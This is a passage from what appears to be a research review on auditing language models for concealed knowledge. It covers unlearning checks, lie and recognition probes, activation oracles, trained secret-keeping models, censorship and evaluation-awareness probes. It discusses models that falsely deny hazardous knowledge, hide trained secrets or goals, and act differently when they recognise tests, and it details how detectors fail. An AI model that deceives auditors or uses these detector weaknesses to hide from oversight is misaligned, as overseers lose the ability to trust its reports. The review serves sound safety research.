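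In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) use a measure that needs no list of answers. They compare the activations for a question about a topic such as Harry Potter with those for the same question without the identifying details. The differences point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the topic and scatter if it doesn't. After unlearning, models with more scatter were harder to prompt into recovering the knowledge, with a correlation of −0.51. That correlation is informative but far too weak to certify that a particular model has forgotten something.

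### Erased or never learned

Dingeto acknowledges that a low score could mean either that the knowledge was erased or that the model never had it. This is a problem for an outside auditor who sees only the final model, but not for a developer who knows what the model could do before unlearning.

Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero (2026), in *Ita-Lib at SVELA*, trained a classifier on the activations of unlearned Llama models to sort fictional people into those retained after unlearning, those targeted for unlearning and those absent from the training data. For each group, the F1 score combines the share of the group that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that group that are correct. The scores were 0.61 to 0.68 for retained people, 0.05 to 0.10 for those targeted for unlearning and 0.21 to 0.23 for those absent from the training data.

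The classifier's training examples were 65% known people, 13% forgotten people and 22% unseen people. If the test cases had the same proportions, random guessing in those proportions would score 0.65, 0.13 and 0.22 on the three groups. The classifier may therefore have learned almost nothing, even about the people the model still knew. Yassine and colleagues suggest instead that forgotten people had come to resemble unseen ones.

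*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested detectors on models where it was certain what each model knew. Kaleem used the birthplaces of invented people as the facts and trained three versions of each of two very small models. The first version learned all the birthplaces and kept them. The second never learned the birthplaces of 48 of the people. Kaleem made the third unlearn those 48 birthplaces but froze its lower layers, so the facts had to remain in those layers.

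The frozen and never-taught versions were almost equally bad at naming the 48 birthplaces. Linear probes told them apart with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91, which supports Dingeto's claim that a probe can find knowledge that a model's answers don't show. When Kaleem unlearned the facts with RMU, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.54, so the model looked as though it had never learned them. But after retraining on half of the 48 people, it improved on the other half much more than a never-taught model did, with an AUROC of 0.82. With NPO, the AUROCs for probes and retraining were both close to 0.6, so the evidence that the two methods give different results is weaker.

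Kaleem did find a way to tell unlearned models from never-taught ones using only output probabilities. Unlearning pushes the probability of a person's true birthplace below what a model never taught about that person would give it. The RMU model gave the correct city a probability about 2,400 times lower, on a geometric average, than the never-taught model did. For every unlearned model, the correct answer's probability separated it from the never-taught version with an AUROC of at least 0.83, when a lower probability is taken to indicate unlearning.

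The result of this test depends on how the auditor words the question. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) compared unlearned models with versions retrained without the unwanted facts. Some of the unlearned models matched the retrained ones on the phrasings used in unlearning, but on new phrasings they assigned the supposedly forgotten facts a higher probability than the retrained ones did. An auditor who used only the original phrasings would have missed this difference.

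Both tests also need a comparison model that was never taught the facts. Kaleem and Yang and Yeung could train one because their models were small and their facts invented. For a large commercial model, developers would have to repeat the original training without the dangerous material, and they use unlearning to avoid that expense.

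## True and false denials in the same words

Researchers have mostly tested lie probes and recognition probes on different data, so it is hard to say which works better. One dataset in *Liars' Bench* allows a closer comparison because many of its lies and honest replies have the same wording.

### Denials of hazardous knowledge

In this dataset, a model sees a multiple-choice question on a subject such as hazardous biology, in a conversation that suggests a harmful purpose. The instructions tell it to say only whether it knows the answer. The benchmark counts a denial as a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer.

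A judge that reads only the text must guess from the question whether the model knows the answer, much as EleutherAI's judge relied on its own knowledge. The judge that the benchmark's developers tested was their strongest detector overall, but it could not detect these lies.

The dataset can also make a poor detector look good. For Llama-3.3-70B, it contains 139 lies and 2,000 honest replies. Denials of knowledge make up 125 of the lies but only 135 of the honest replies. A rule that flags every denial cannot tell a true denial from a false one, but it still catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags only 7% of the honest replies, for an AUROC of 0.916.

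This imbalance may also explain some very low scores. Moustafa and colleagues tested six kinds of probe on Mistral's denials, and five of them scored between 0.12 and 0.19. They concluded that a model represents direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler explanation is that the probes responded to the wording. In Llama's middle layer, Al Zami and colleagues found that about one random direction in 40 scored above 0.926 on the full dataset, and reversing such a direction would give a score below 0.074. They also tried a direction that contrasts flattering characters with blunt ones. It scored 0.167 on the full dataset but 0.686 among replies with identical wording.

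### Two directions built without labelled lies

Al Zami and colleagues compared two ways of finding a direction in a model's activations. Each produces a list of weights, like a linear probe, but neither needs examples labelled as lies.

The extended persona direction is the model's average activation when role-playing 12 deceptive characters minus its average when role-playing 13 honest ones. Mahadik and Skapars had already used eight of the deceptive characters and seven of the honest ones. Those eight mostly control what they disclose, so the researchers added four who know an answer and claim not to, including a "feigned novice" and an "amnesiac witness". They also added six honest characters, three who don't know the answer and three who know it and give it. The model answered 30 questions as each character under five versions of the character's instructions, and a judge model discarded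 replies that were not fully in character.

The knowledge direction comes from questions. Claude wrote 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about unrecorded details of real places. The researchers put each question into the benchmark's template and wrote the reply themselves, once as "I do not know the answer." and once as a slightly longer denial. They then averaged the activations over the reply's tokens:

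knowledge direction = average after answerable questions − average after unanswerable questions

The same two denials follow every question, so the difference cannot come from the wording of the reply. This method is closer to a recognition test than the persona direction is, because it tests whether the model knows the answer. But it doesn't compare a correct answer with foils, and it can't reveal what the answer is.

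### Scores on identical replies

The main test on Llama used the 190 identical denials mentioned earlier. The researchers also scored these replies with 1,000 random directions, and the middle 95% of those scores went up to 0.733. A direction therefore has to score above 0.733, not just above 0.5, to show that its result isn't just luck.

The knowledge direction scored 0.793 and the extended persona direction 0.721. The table gives the results for all four models at the middle layer. The lie probe is a logistic regression trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions.

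| Model | Lies / honest denials | Knowledge | Extended persona | Lie probe | Top of random range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 / 112 | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.779 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 494 / 729 | 0.840 | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 / 128 | 0.602 | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 / 85 | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.481 | 0.622 |

Mistral provides the best evidence for the knowledge direction. It has by far the most replies, and the direction scored above the random range at all 16 depths the researchers tested. They had also fixed the method and layer before looking at Mistral's results, whereas on Llama they designed the direction after seeing other detectors fail on this dataset. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's 0.793 runs from 0.728 to 0.852, so its lower end falls just below the top of the random range.

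The researchers had to assemble the comparisons for Qwen and Gemma from the benchmark's raw files, and Gemma's replies share only an opening sentence. The knowledge direction scored barely above the random range on Qwen and not above it on Gemma, but Gemma's 34 lies are too few for a firm conclusion. On a slightly wider set of Gemma's denials, the direction scored 0.378, ranking honest denials above lies.

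Even with the good scores, an auditor could not judge a single reply with confidence. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of honest denials would catch about 31% of the lies on Llama, 41% on Mistral and 10% on Qwen.

The persona results show how much the wording had been helping to separate lies from honest replies. A direction built from only the ten new characters had a balanced accuracy of 0.910 on Llama's full dataset. At the benchmark's threshold, it flagged 88% of the lies and none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials. These errors barely lowered its balanced accuracy because so few of the honest replies are denials. On the replies with identical wording, it scored 0.712, within the random range.

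But wording does not explain everything. On Mistral, the persona direction built from Mahadik and Skapars's original characters scored 0.784, clearly above the random range, so some persona directions may carry information about false denials in some models.

### A lie probe does as well on Llama

On Llama, the knowledge direction scored only 0.014 higher than the lie probe, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.044, so there is no good evidence that testing for knowledge works better than testing for lies on this model. On Mistral, the knowledge direction scored 0.073 higher, with an interval from 0.053 to 0.095.

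The lie probe's success on Llama depended on its training examples. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on more realistic examples, 3,285 of Llama's own lies and honest answers, its score on the identical denials fell to 0.686. Its average across the whole benchmark, however, rose from 0.778 to 0.878.

The two detectors may also have done equally well because both responded to differences between the questions rather than to knowledge or lying. Llama's replies are identical, but its lies follow questions it can answer and its honest denials follow questions it can't. The questions it can answer may cover more familiar topics or use simpler language, and a probe could detect that without detecting what the model knows.

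*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) warns about this problem in research on whether models know an answer. For example, researchers sometimes treat questions about events after a model's training as questions it cannot answer, so a probe may learn only to recognise questions about recent events. The paper's remedy is to compare each probe with a classifier given only the text of the question, because a probe that does no better has gained nothing from the activations.

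The questions used to find the knowledge direction have this weakness, since a text classifier could tell the answerable ones from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. Al Zami and colleagues had Claude write a second set of more closely matched pairs, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to 86%. The direction from the second set was nearly the same as the first and scored 0.796 on Llama's identical denials. The result doesn't depend on one particular set of questions, but the classifier could still separate most of the second set.

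All the questions in the benchmark are meant to have answers, so a direction that only detected impossible questions should fail on it. This makes the crudest shortcut less likely, but a direction that detected familiar subjects could still succeed. Al Zami and colleagues conclude that their result is consistent with detecting knowledge but does not establish it.

### A secret about the user

If the knowledge direction detects knowledge in general, it should also work on secrets unrelated to weapons. Al Zami and colleagues tested it on the models in *Liars' Bench* that keep the user's gender secret. Both the lies and the honest replies in this test are denials.

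They rebuilt the direction inside the trained version of Llama, and it scored 0.861, above the random range, which ended at 0.824. When they ran the same conversations through the original Llama, which had never learned the secret, the score was 0.629, so most of the signal came from the training rather than the text. But a version of the direction built without the benchmark's template scored only 0.747, within the random range.

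The test failed on Mistral. The knowledge direction scored 0.440, while the random range extended to 0.765. The extended persona direction and the lie probe did no better, scoring 0.406 and 0.400.

The Mistral model may not have believed what it was supposed to hide, so some of the denials counted as lies may have been sincere. Cooney and colleagues found that the benchmark's male version of this secret led a model to treat the user as a man in only 49% of new situations, although none of those situations strictly required the belief. This explanation would also weaken the positive result on Llama, because the two models were meant to learn the same kind of secret. The lies and honest denials also concern different topics, so even a perfect score would be hard to interpret.

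### Other kinds of lie

False denials of knowledge are a narrow target for a probe. On Llama, the extended persona direction beat the knowledge direction on four of the five datasets. The gap was largest when the model tried to convince the user of something false about itself, where the persona direction scored 0.912 and the knowledge direction scored 0.641. On insider trading, the scores were 0.980 and 0.881. The knowledge direction did better only when the model gave wrong answers to hazardous questions, scoring 0.830 against 0.712.

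Al Zami and colleagues also added the scores from the two directions, after dividing each score by how much it varied on everyday replies. The next table shows the average AUROC over each model's benchmark datasets.

| Model | Knowledge | Extended persona | Sum of the two | Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.825 | 0.899 | 0.906 | 0.778 |
| Mistral | 0.775 | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.766 |
| Qwen | 0.546 | 0.441 | 0.533 | 0.498 |
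| Gemma | 0.515 | 0.900 | 0.847 | 0.783 |

The sum beat the lie probe on all four models, though both were close to chance on Qwen. On Llama, it kept nearly all of the knowledge direction's advantage on identical denials, scoring 0.787, but its average was not significantly better than that of the persona direction alone. On Gemma, adding the knowledge direction made the detector worse.

The persona direction has its own weaknesses. Qwen stayed fully in character in only 28% of its role-play replies, compared with 69% for Llama. Rewriting the instructions raised Qwen's figure to 69%, but the direction still did worse than ordinary probes. On Llama, the researchers also tested whether the improvement over the original persona direction came from their ten new characters. Adding random characters to a random persona direction improved it by as much about one time in six.

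Combining the directions did not help at strict thresholds. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of each dataset's honest replies, the persona direction caught 47% of Llama's lies, compared with 38% for the sum, 32% for the lie probe and 21% for the knowledge direction.

The sum also did worse than the lie probe on new data. On lies that Cooney and colleagues' institute had collected from Llama, it scored 0.960, slightly below the lie probe's 0.971. On similar lies from Gemma, the sum scored 0.625, the lie probe 0.932, and the knowledge direction alone 0.236.

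Al Zami and colleagues then fixed their procedure and applied their detectors to the hidden test data from *Aletheia's Quest*. They could run the detectors on eight of the ten datasets. The sum averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th among 30 entries. The persona direction alone averaged 0.705 and would have come 11th, while the lie probe averaged 0.784 and would have come fifth. The best entry averaged 0.868.

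The knowledge direction caused much of the sum's poor performance. On one specially trained model, the persona direction alone scored 0.604, but the knowledge direction scored 0.206 and lowered the sum to 0.189. On two more models in the contest, which had a secret about the user's gender, the sum scored 0.771 and 0.798, both within the random range. Including the models' written reasoning raised the sum's overall average to 0.758, but the persona direction alone still scored higher, at 0.799.

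### Knowing the answer and lying about it

A high score on the identical denials also can't show whether a detector has picked up knowledge or lying. A model that says "I do not know the answer" is lying if it knows the answer and honest if it doesn't, so "knows the answer" and "is lying" are the same label for every reply in the test. Jayabahu described this problem in training data rather than test data, where a probe's labels could stand for either the truth or the required answer.

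Truthful claims to know an answer could distinguish a lie detector from a knowledge detector, because the model has the knowledge but isn't lying. Most of the honest replies in Llama's full dataset are of this kind. A perfect lie detector would score 1 on that dataset, whereas a perfect knowledge detector would score about 0.5, because it would rate truthful claims and false denials equally high. The knowledge direction scored 0.865, but that score depends on whether replies are worded as denials or assertions. When Al Zami and colleagues removed the part of the direction that distinguishes the two wordings, the score fell to 0.349. Neither score matches that of a perfect lie detector or a perfect knowledge detector.

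In a small steering experiment, the researchers subtracted the knowledge direction from Llama's activations while it processed hazardous questions with no pressure to lie. The model then denied knowing the answer to 70% of the questions, up from 5%, while random directions of the same size raised the share by at most ten percentage points. The model still gave the answers when asked for them, so the direction may affect whether it reports knowing something more than whether it can produce the answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because adding the direction had no useful effect and subtracting it did not change the replies to general-knowledge questions.

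Researchers could remove the difference between questions by asking the same question of models that know different things. *Rift* does this with a "naive liar", a model trained to give the same wrong answers as a lying model without having learned the right ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept the question and the reply the same when they compared true and false denials of one hidden goal. But the replies in such tests come from different models, and a probe may learn to tell the models apart.

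A test based on Dingeto's method would need only one model. The hazardous questions already come with four options, so a recognition probe could compare the activations at each option before the model's denial. If the probe picked the correct option much more often before false denials than before honest ones, familiarity with the subject would no longer be an adequate explanation.

This test would require a reliable answer key, which the hazardous questions may not have. They come from WMDP, which Cooney and colleagues checked using a model. It flagged a wrong answer in the key for 20% of questions, several defensible answers for 8% and no correct answer for 2%. A probe that correctly identified what the probed model believed would be marked wrong on many of those questions.

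## Which hidden facts a recognition test can ask about

Unlike the hazardous questions, most things an auditor might want to find out about a model don't come with a list of possible answers. She has to write the list herself, which is much harder for some kinds of secrets than for others.

| Hidden fact | Example | Can she write fair foils? |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld answer | The answer to a chemistry question | Usually, because experts know the answer and can write plausible wrong ones |
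| Fact instilled by training | An invented person's birthplace | Yes, if she knows what kind of fact it is |
| Censored event | A symbol of the 1989 Tiananmen protests | Yes, but the foils should be equally familiar and sensitive |
| Hidden goal | Promoting a particular company | Only once she has narrowed down the kind of goal |
| Trigger | A password that unlocks a behaviour | Rarely, because almost any text could be a trigger |
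| Past action | Deleting a file | Often, from the record of what the agent did |
| Awareness of being tested | Treating a request as an exam | Not within one question, so she has to compare whole prompts |

If the auditor has a short list of possible triggers, she can put each one in a prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which is simpler than reading activations.

When the hidden fact is a past action, the model may respond to a name only because it has just read it. This could happen if an agent deleted one of five files and the conversation mentions only that file. Good foils would be files that the agent opened but did not delete. The auditor also has to run the test in the same conversation, or restore its text, because a language model does not normally remember earlier conversations.

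Hidden goals are harder to ask about. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. An auditor who had this list could test for one behaviour using the other 13 as foils. But the behaviours would not be equally plausible, since an ordinary chatbot is more likely to flatter people than to have a secret loyalty. The developer of a new model would also not have such a list.

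### Checking, choosing and searching

Suppose a company's shopping assistant secretly favours Corvane, one of five fictional firms. An auditor asks the assistant which firm it promotes and applies a recognition probe like Dingeto's to each name. Dingeto tested his probe on factual questions, so this example assumes it also works for loyalties. The auditor uses a copy of the model from before the suspicious training as a control. All the scores are invented.

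| Firm | Suspect model | Original model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldermere | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Brantwick | 2.4 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| Corvane | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Dunholt | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Estrel | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

If an informant has already named Corvane, the auditor only needs to check one known secret. The scores for the other four firms give her a baseline, and Corvane's score clearly stands out from it.

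If she knows only that the model favours one of the five, she has to choose from a list of candidates. Some firm will always score highest, so she needs a threshold. Suppose a firm that the model does not favour has a 1% chance of passing it. With five such firms and independent scores, the chance that at least one passes is 4.9%. If she lists 200 to be safe, the chance rises to 87%.

Now suppose she leaves Corvane off the list and includes a sixth firm, Fenlow, which scores 2.7 in the suspect model and 2.6 in the original. Estrel now scores highest in the suspect model, but only because its name also scores highly in the original. When she subtracts the original scores, Aldermere leads with 0.9. Aldermere may sell the same products as Corvane, so that training the model to praise Corvane also raised Aldermere's score. She might well get the same false lead if she reworded the question.

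A strict threshold of 2 would protect Aldermere, but the auditor would find nothing and might wrongly clear the model. She could add "another firm" to the list, as police examiners do when they search for a missing person. But that phrase isn't a firm's name, so its score would be hard to compare with the others.

If she does not even know that the secret concerns a firm, she has to search without a list of candidates, and a recognition probe cannot do that alone.

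### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared ways of finding secrets they trained into models. Their word models give hints about a word such as "gold" but never write it. Their instruction model follows commands written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits, but does not reveal the commands. Their gender models, like those in *Liars' Bench*, act on the user's gender but deny knowing it.

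A smaller language model played the auditor. It saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of whichever tool the researchers were testing. It had one guess at the word, five at the instruction, and a choice between two genders. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, so even the word task was easier than a search in which the auditor doesn't know what kind of thing the model is hiding.

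Two of the tools work on activations. The logit lens converts the activations at a middle layer into likely next words, as if that layer were the last. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, which researchers try to label. On ordinary requests, both tools helped the auditor in most settings. They did not help when applied to the original models, except that the original instruction model could already decode some Base64. This difference is good evidence that the tools were picking up the trained secrets.

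The tools that read activations were less useful when the model was asked directly for its secret, and almost nothing worked on the word models. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations. A recognition test might avoid this problem by showing the model the candidate words, but Cywiński and colleagues did not try one.

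The best methods worked without reading the model's activations. In one, called prefilling, the researchers wrote the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. Prefilling succeeded more than 90% of the time with the instruction and gender models. A related method, in which the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, worked about as well.

The training data also affected how easy the secrets were to find. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained the word and gender models without mixing in ordinary conversations. This narrow training biased the word models' activations towards the secret, so the tools that read activations worked unrealistically well on those models.

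### Asking another model to describe the activations

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible way to search. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers record activations from the suspect model and add them to the oracle's own activations at a row of placeholder tokens. They then ask the oracle a question in ordinary words, such as "What is the secret word?"

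Each oracle trained on about a million examples. In some, it had to work out what instructions a model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted the words before or after the recorded activations. None of the training activations came from a model with a secret trained into it.

On the models built by Cywiński and colleagues, an oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For the hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle still succeeded much less often than prefilling.

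Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, measured how much a list of candidate words helps the oracle identify a secret word. They used 20 copies of each model, with every copy trained to keep a different word secret. The oracle either answered freely or scored all 20 words, in which case the highest-scoring word counted as its answer. Guessing at random from the list would be right 5% of the time.

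| Suspect model | Correct, free answer | Correct, choice of 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

This is close to a well-designed recognition test, because each word is the critical item for one copy and a foil for the other 19. Ambach and colleagues used the same safeguard when they varied which objects their students stole.

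When the oracle answered freely and got it wrong, it almost never named another of the 20 words. It usually wrote something generic, such as "secret" or "password", or nothing. Scoring the words on the list recovered the right one in 32% to 48% of these cases, so the oracle often had useful information that it left out of its answer.

However, the true word was always on the list. If an auditor left it out, this method would still pick a listed word, as the recognition probe would in the Corvane example. An unusually low confidence score might reveal the omission, but the experiment did not test that.

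Torrielli and colleagues think the hardest case, and the most important for auditing, is the one with no list and no known examples. They suggest asking the oracle the same question 20 times and checking the most frequent answers first. Agreement between the answers separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89. Asking the oracle how confident it was did not help, and on Gemma-2-9B it nearly always answered "100".

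Karvonen and colleagues came closer to an open search. They trained six models on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, then gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after training and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. A second model used the oracle's answers to guess what had changed. Its guesses scored 2 out of 5 on average, enough to identify the subject of the advice. A specialised method scored about the same. The auditor needed the original model but not a list of possible subjects.

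Oracles also fail to recover many of the facts a model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods. The models correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these facts. Given only the activations for a person's name, the oracle answered about 14% correctly on the open models, compared with 5% without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35% correctly.

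A correct answer can also mislead, because an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns. Such reconstruction can't explain success on the secret words, which never appear in the text, but it could explain success in an audit where the conversation contains clues.

### Events that a model has learned to censor

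Secrets that researchers train into a model may be unusually easy or hard to find, so *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models that censor subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Two Qwen models answered 90 questions on 12 topics. The researchers compared the replies with more than 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored model and checked with another.

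Across ten replies to each question, the smaller Qwen model correctly stated 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it stated 73%. This training could not have taught it those facts, so it must have known many of them already. Showing a model 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions also worked well, both on the two Qwen models and on much larger Chinese models. Sparse autoencoders revealed little beyond what was already in the text.

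Having the model write the user's side of the conversation made the Qwen models less honest, though it was one of the best methods on the artificial secrets. Success on models trained to keep a secret therefore doesn't reliably predict what will work on censorship.

Casademunt and colleagues also tried to detect false replies. They showed a Qwen model its own reply as though another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Lie probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions did about as well on the smaller Qwen model but worse on the larger one. The researchers had chosen the probes' instructions partly by their results on ten censored questions, which gave the probes some advantage.

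Facts about censored events would suit a recognition test, but the auditor would have to choose the foils carefully. If the test listed the Tank Man, the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks, alongside four harmless images, a strong response to him might reflect training to avoid a sensitive subject. Images from other censored events would make better foils.

### Recognising a test

A model that can recognize tests could behave well only during them. Researchers cannot simply ask the model whether it is being tested, because the question itself suggests a test. Instead, they compare its activations on whole prompts from tests with its activations on whole prompts from ordinary use. The ordinary prompts serve as foils, so they should match the test prompts in every other respect.

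Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such probes for Llama-3.3-70B. The best probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.829. The probe they used for further experiments scored 0.816, while prompt length alone scored 0.584. They applied that probe to four sets of scenarios meant to catch models deceiving people. It classified 37% of the prompts in one set as tests, 81% and 94% in two others, and 100% in the fourth, which was about insider trading. If the probe is right, the model represents many of these scenarios as artificial.

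The probe may have responded to the format, however. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on a smaller Llama model to separate exam questions from ordinary requests. When a language model rewrote ordinary requests as exam questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, but it classified none of the conversational test items as tests. After training on tests and ordinary requests in both formats, it misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test items. But the examples used to train and check the retrained probe came from the same four collections, so it may have learned to recognise the collections.

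*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used better-matched foils. The two prompts in each of its 16 pairs share the same task and are similar in style and length, but one presents the task as a test and the other as a real request. Even so, a probe could learn to detect words such as "benchmark" without detecting any belief the model has about the situation.

Wording strongly affects the results. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, using the same tasks throughout. In four Qwen models of different sizes, 21 of the 36 combinations suggested that larger models were more aware of tests, and 15 suggested the opposite. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores.

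Labelling prompts as tests also doesn't show which ones the model recognised as tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a Qwen model to include the symbol § in its reply whenever it thought it was in a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. When the prompt said it was not a test, the symbol appeared in under 1% of replies. On one set of harmful requests, telling the model it was a test raised the rate from 5% to 94%.

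The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. Across four sets of prompts, the best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 and the best activation oracle method 0.63. The best version of a method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.72. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of many versions after seeing the results. The symbol is also an imperfect label. Without a hint in the prompt, it appeared mostly on exam-style questions and rarely on harmful requests, although the original model sometimes wrote that such requests looked like tests.

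### Detecting that a model is hiding something

An auditor could avoid a long search if she could first tell whether a model is hiding anything. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, tried to detect this from ordinary text. They prompted or trained models to hide what they knew about one of five subjects, such as athletes or wars. They then asked the models for short stories and trained a classifier to distinguish these from stories by the unaltered models.

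The classifier was more than 95% accurate on models trained to hide a subject, even when neither the model nor the subject was in its training data. But it may have been detecting damage from the concealment training, which had made the models' writing more repetitive and less fluent. In a separate test on Qwen models, it detected trained concealment at every size up to 32 billion parameters.

Concealment by instruction was much harder to detect. The classifier was at most 73% accurate on models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, even when trained on stories from the same model. It did no better than chance on Llama's 70-billion-parameter model and on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Larger classifiers did not help.

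Ashok and colleagues did not examine activations, so their results do not rule out a probe that detects concealment in large models. They recommend giving auditors the model's weights. An auditor who runs the model herself can leave out any hidden prompt, including any instruction in it to conceal something.

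## Whether the human test's safeguards hold for models

The case for giving language models a version of the concealed information test rests on an argument about people. It has three premises:

1. Someone without the knowledge finds the foils as plausible as the critical item.
2. Someone with the knowledge responds to the critical item without any training to do so.
3. Innocent people seldom have the knowledge.

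If all three premises hold, a consistent response to the critical item is evidence against the suspect. Each premise is weaker for a language model than for a burglary suspect, but an auditor has controls that no police examiner has.

### Foils that an ignorant model can see through

Suppose an auditor gives a model 20 questions with four options each, and flags it if a recognition probe picks the correct option at least 10 times. If the model knows none of the answers and nothing else makes the correct options stand out to it, the probe has a 25% chance of being right on each question, and the auditor will wrongly flag the model 1.4% of the time. If something other than knowledge raises that chance to 35%, she will wrongly flag it about 12% of the time, and at 40%, about 24%.

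These hit rates are realistic. Dingeto's probe picked the correct option 28% to 40% of the time on questions whose answers the models did not know. Some question sets are much easier to guess. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, the set of hazardous questions that many of these studies use. A probe that had learned only to prefer long options would flag an ignorant model 44% of the time.

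Language models are also good at exploiting such clues. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the options without the question. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of a set of school science questions right. In one case, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which also answered the hidden question correctly, Gemini chose the bottle.

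The models often recalled relevant facts or inferred the missing question, so not all of this success came from superficial clues. A model that can reconstruct a question and answer it does know the answer. But a model can also rule out foils with common knowledge, in which case a hit doesn't show that it knows the dangerous fact.

Asking more questions protects an innocent suspect if the foils are fair, but makes a false positive more likely if they are not. With 200 questions, a cut-off of 64 hits gives roughly the same false-positive rate as before when the options are interchangeable, and a much higher rate when they are not.

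| Chance of a hit for an ignorant model | Flagged: 20 questions, 10 hits | Flagged: 200 questions, 64 hits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 4.8% | 29% |
| 35% | 12% | 83% |
| 40% | 24% | 99% |

The auditor can instead base the cut-off on a measured hit rate. If ignorant models score 40%, requiring 13 hits out of 20 lowers the false-positive rate to 2.1%. But if the probe finds 70% of a model's concealed answers, the lowest figure among Dingeto's eight models, she will catch that model 77% of the time under this stricter rule, instead of 98%. With 200 questions and a cut-off of 110, false positives and misses would each have a probability below one in 10,000, provided the questions are independent and the 40% figure is right.

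Measuring that rate is difficult because Dingeto's unknown questions may include some that a model partly knows. Suppose the model recognises the answers to a fifth of these questions, and the probe finds 85% of those answers and 25% of the rest. The measured rate will be 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 25% = 37%, even though the foils are fair. The auditor would then set her cut-off too high and miss models that are hiding something.

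To tell unfair foils from partial knowledge, Dingeto needs a model that never learned the answers. O'Brien and colleagues have released suitable models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some from scratch on ordinary text and others from scratch on text from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology. If a recognition probe also scored 37% on a filtered model, unfair foils would be the likely cause. Dingeto did not test these models, and the filtered ones may still have learned enough general biology to eliminate some foils.

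O'Brien and colleagues found more evidence that multiple-choice scores can easily mislead. They trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the same subject and expected the models' scores to fall, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the options. They also made a fairer test by discarding every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. An auditor could screen her foils in the same way.

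### A response that nobody trained

In the human test, the examiner uses a sensor to compare responses that nobody trained, such as a burglar's sweating at the word "coat". By contrast, a researcher usually builds a recognition probe by fitting a direction to questions with known answers, and anything that distinguishes the correct options from the foils can influence that direction. The knowledge direction that Al Zami and colleagues built has this weakness.

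Dingeto's method without labels is closer to the human test, because it looks only for the directions in which the options differ most. If correct options lie towards one end of such a direction, the model was already treating them differently before anyone fitted a probe. On the school science questions, this method's accuracy was 0.889, compared with 0.898 for the ordinary one. Dingeto used labels to choose among the directions, but picking the best of a few irrelevant directions would not raise accuracy from 0.25 to almost 0.9.

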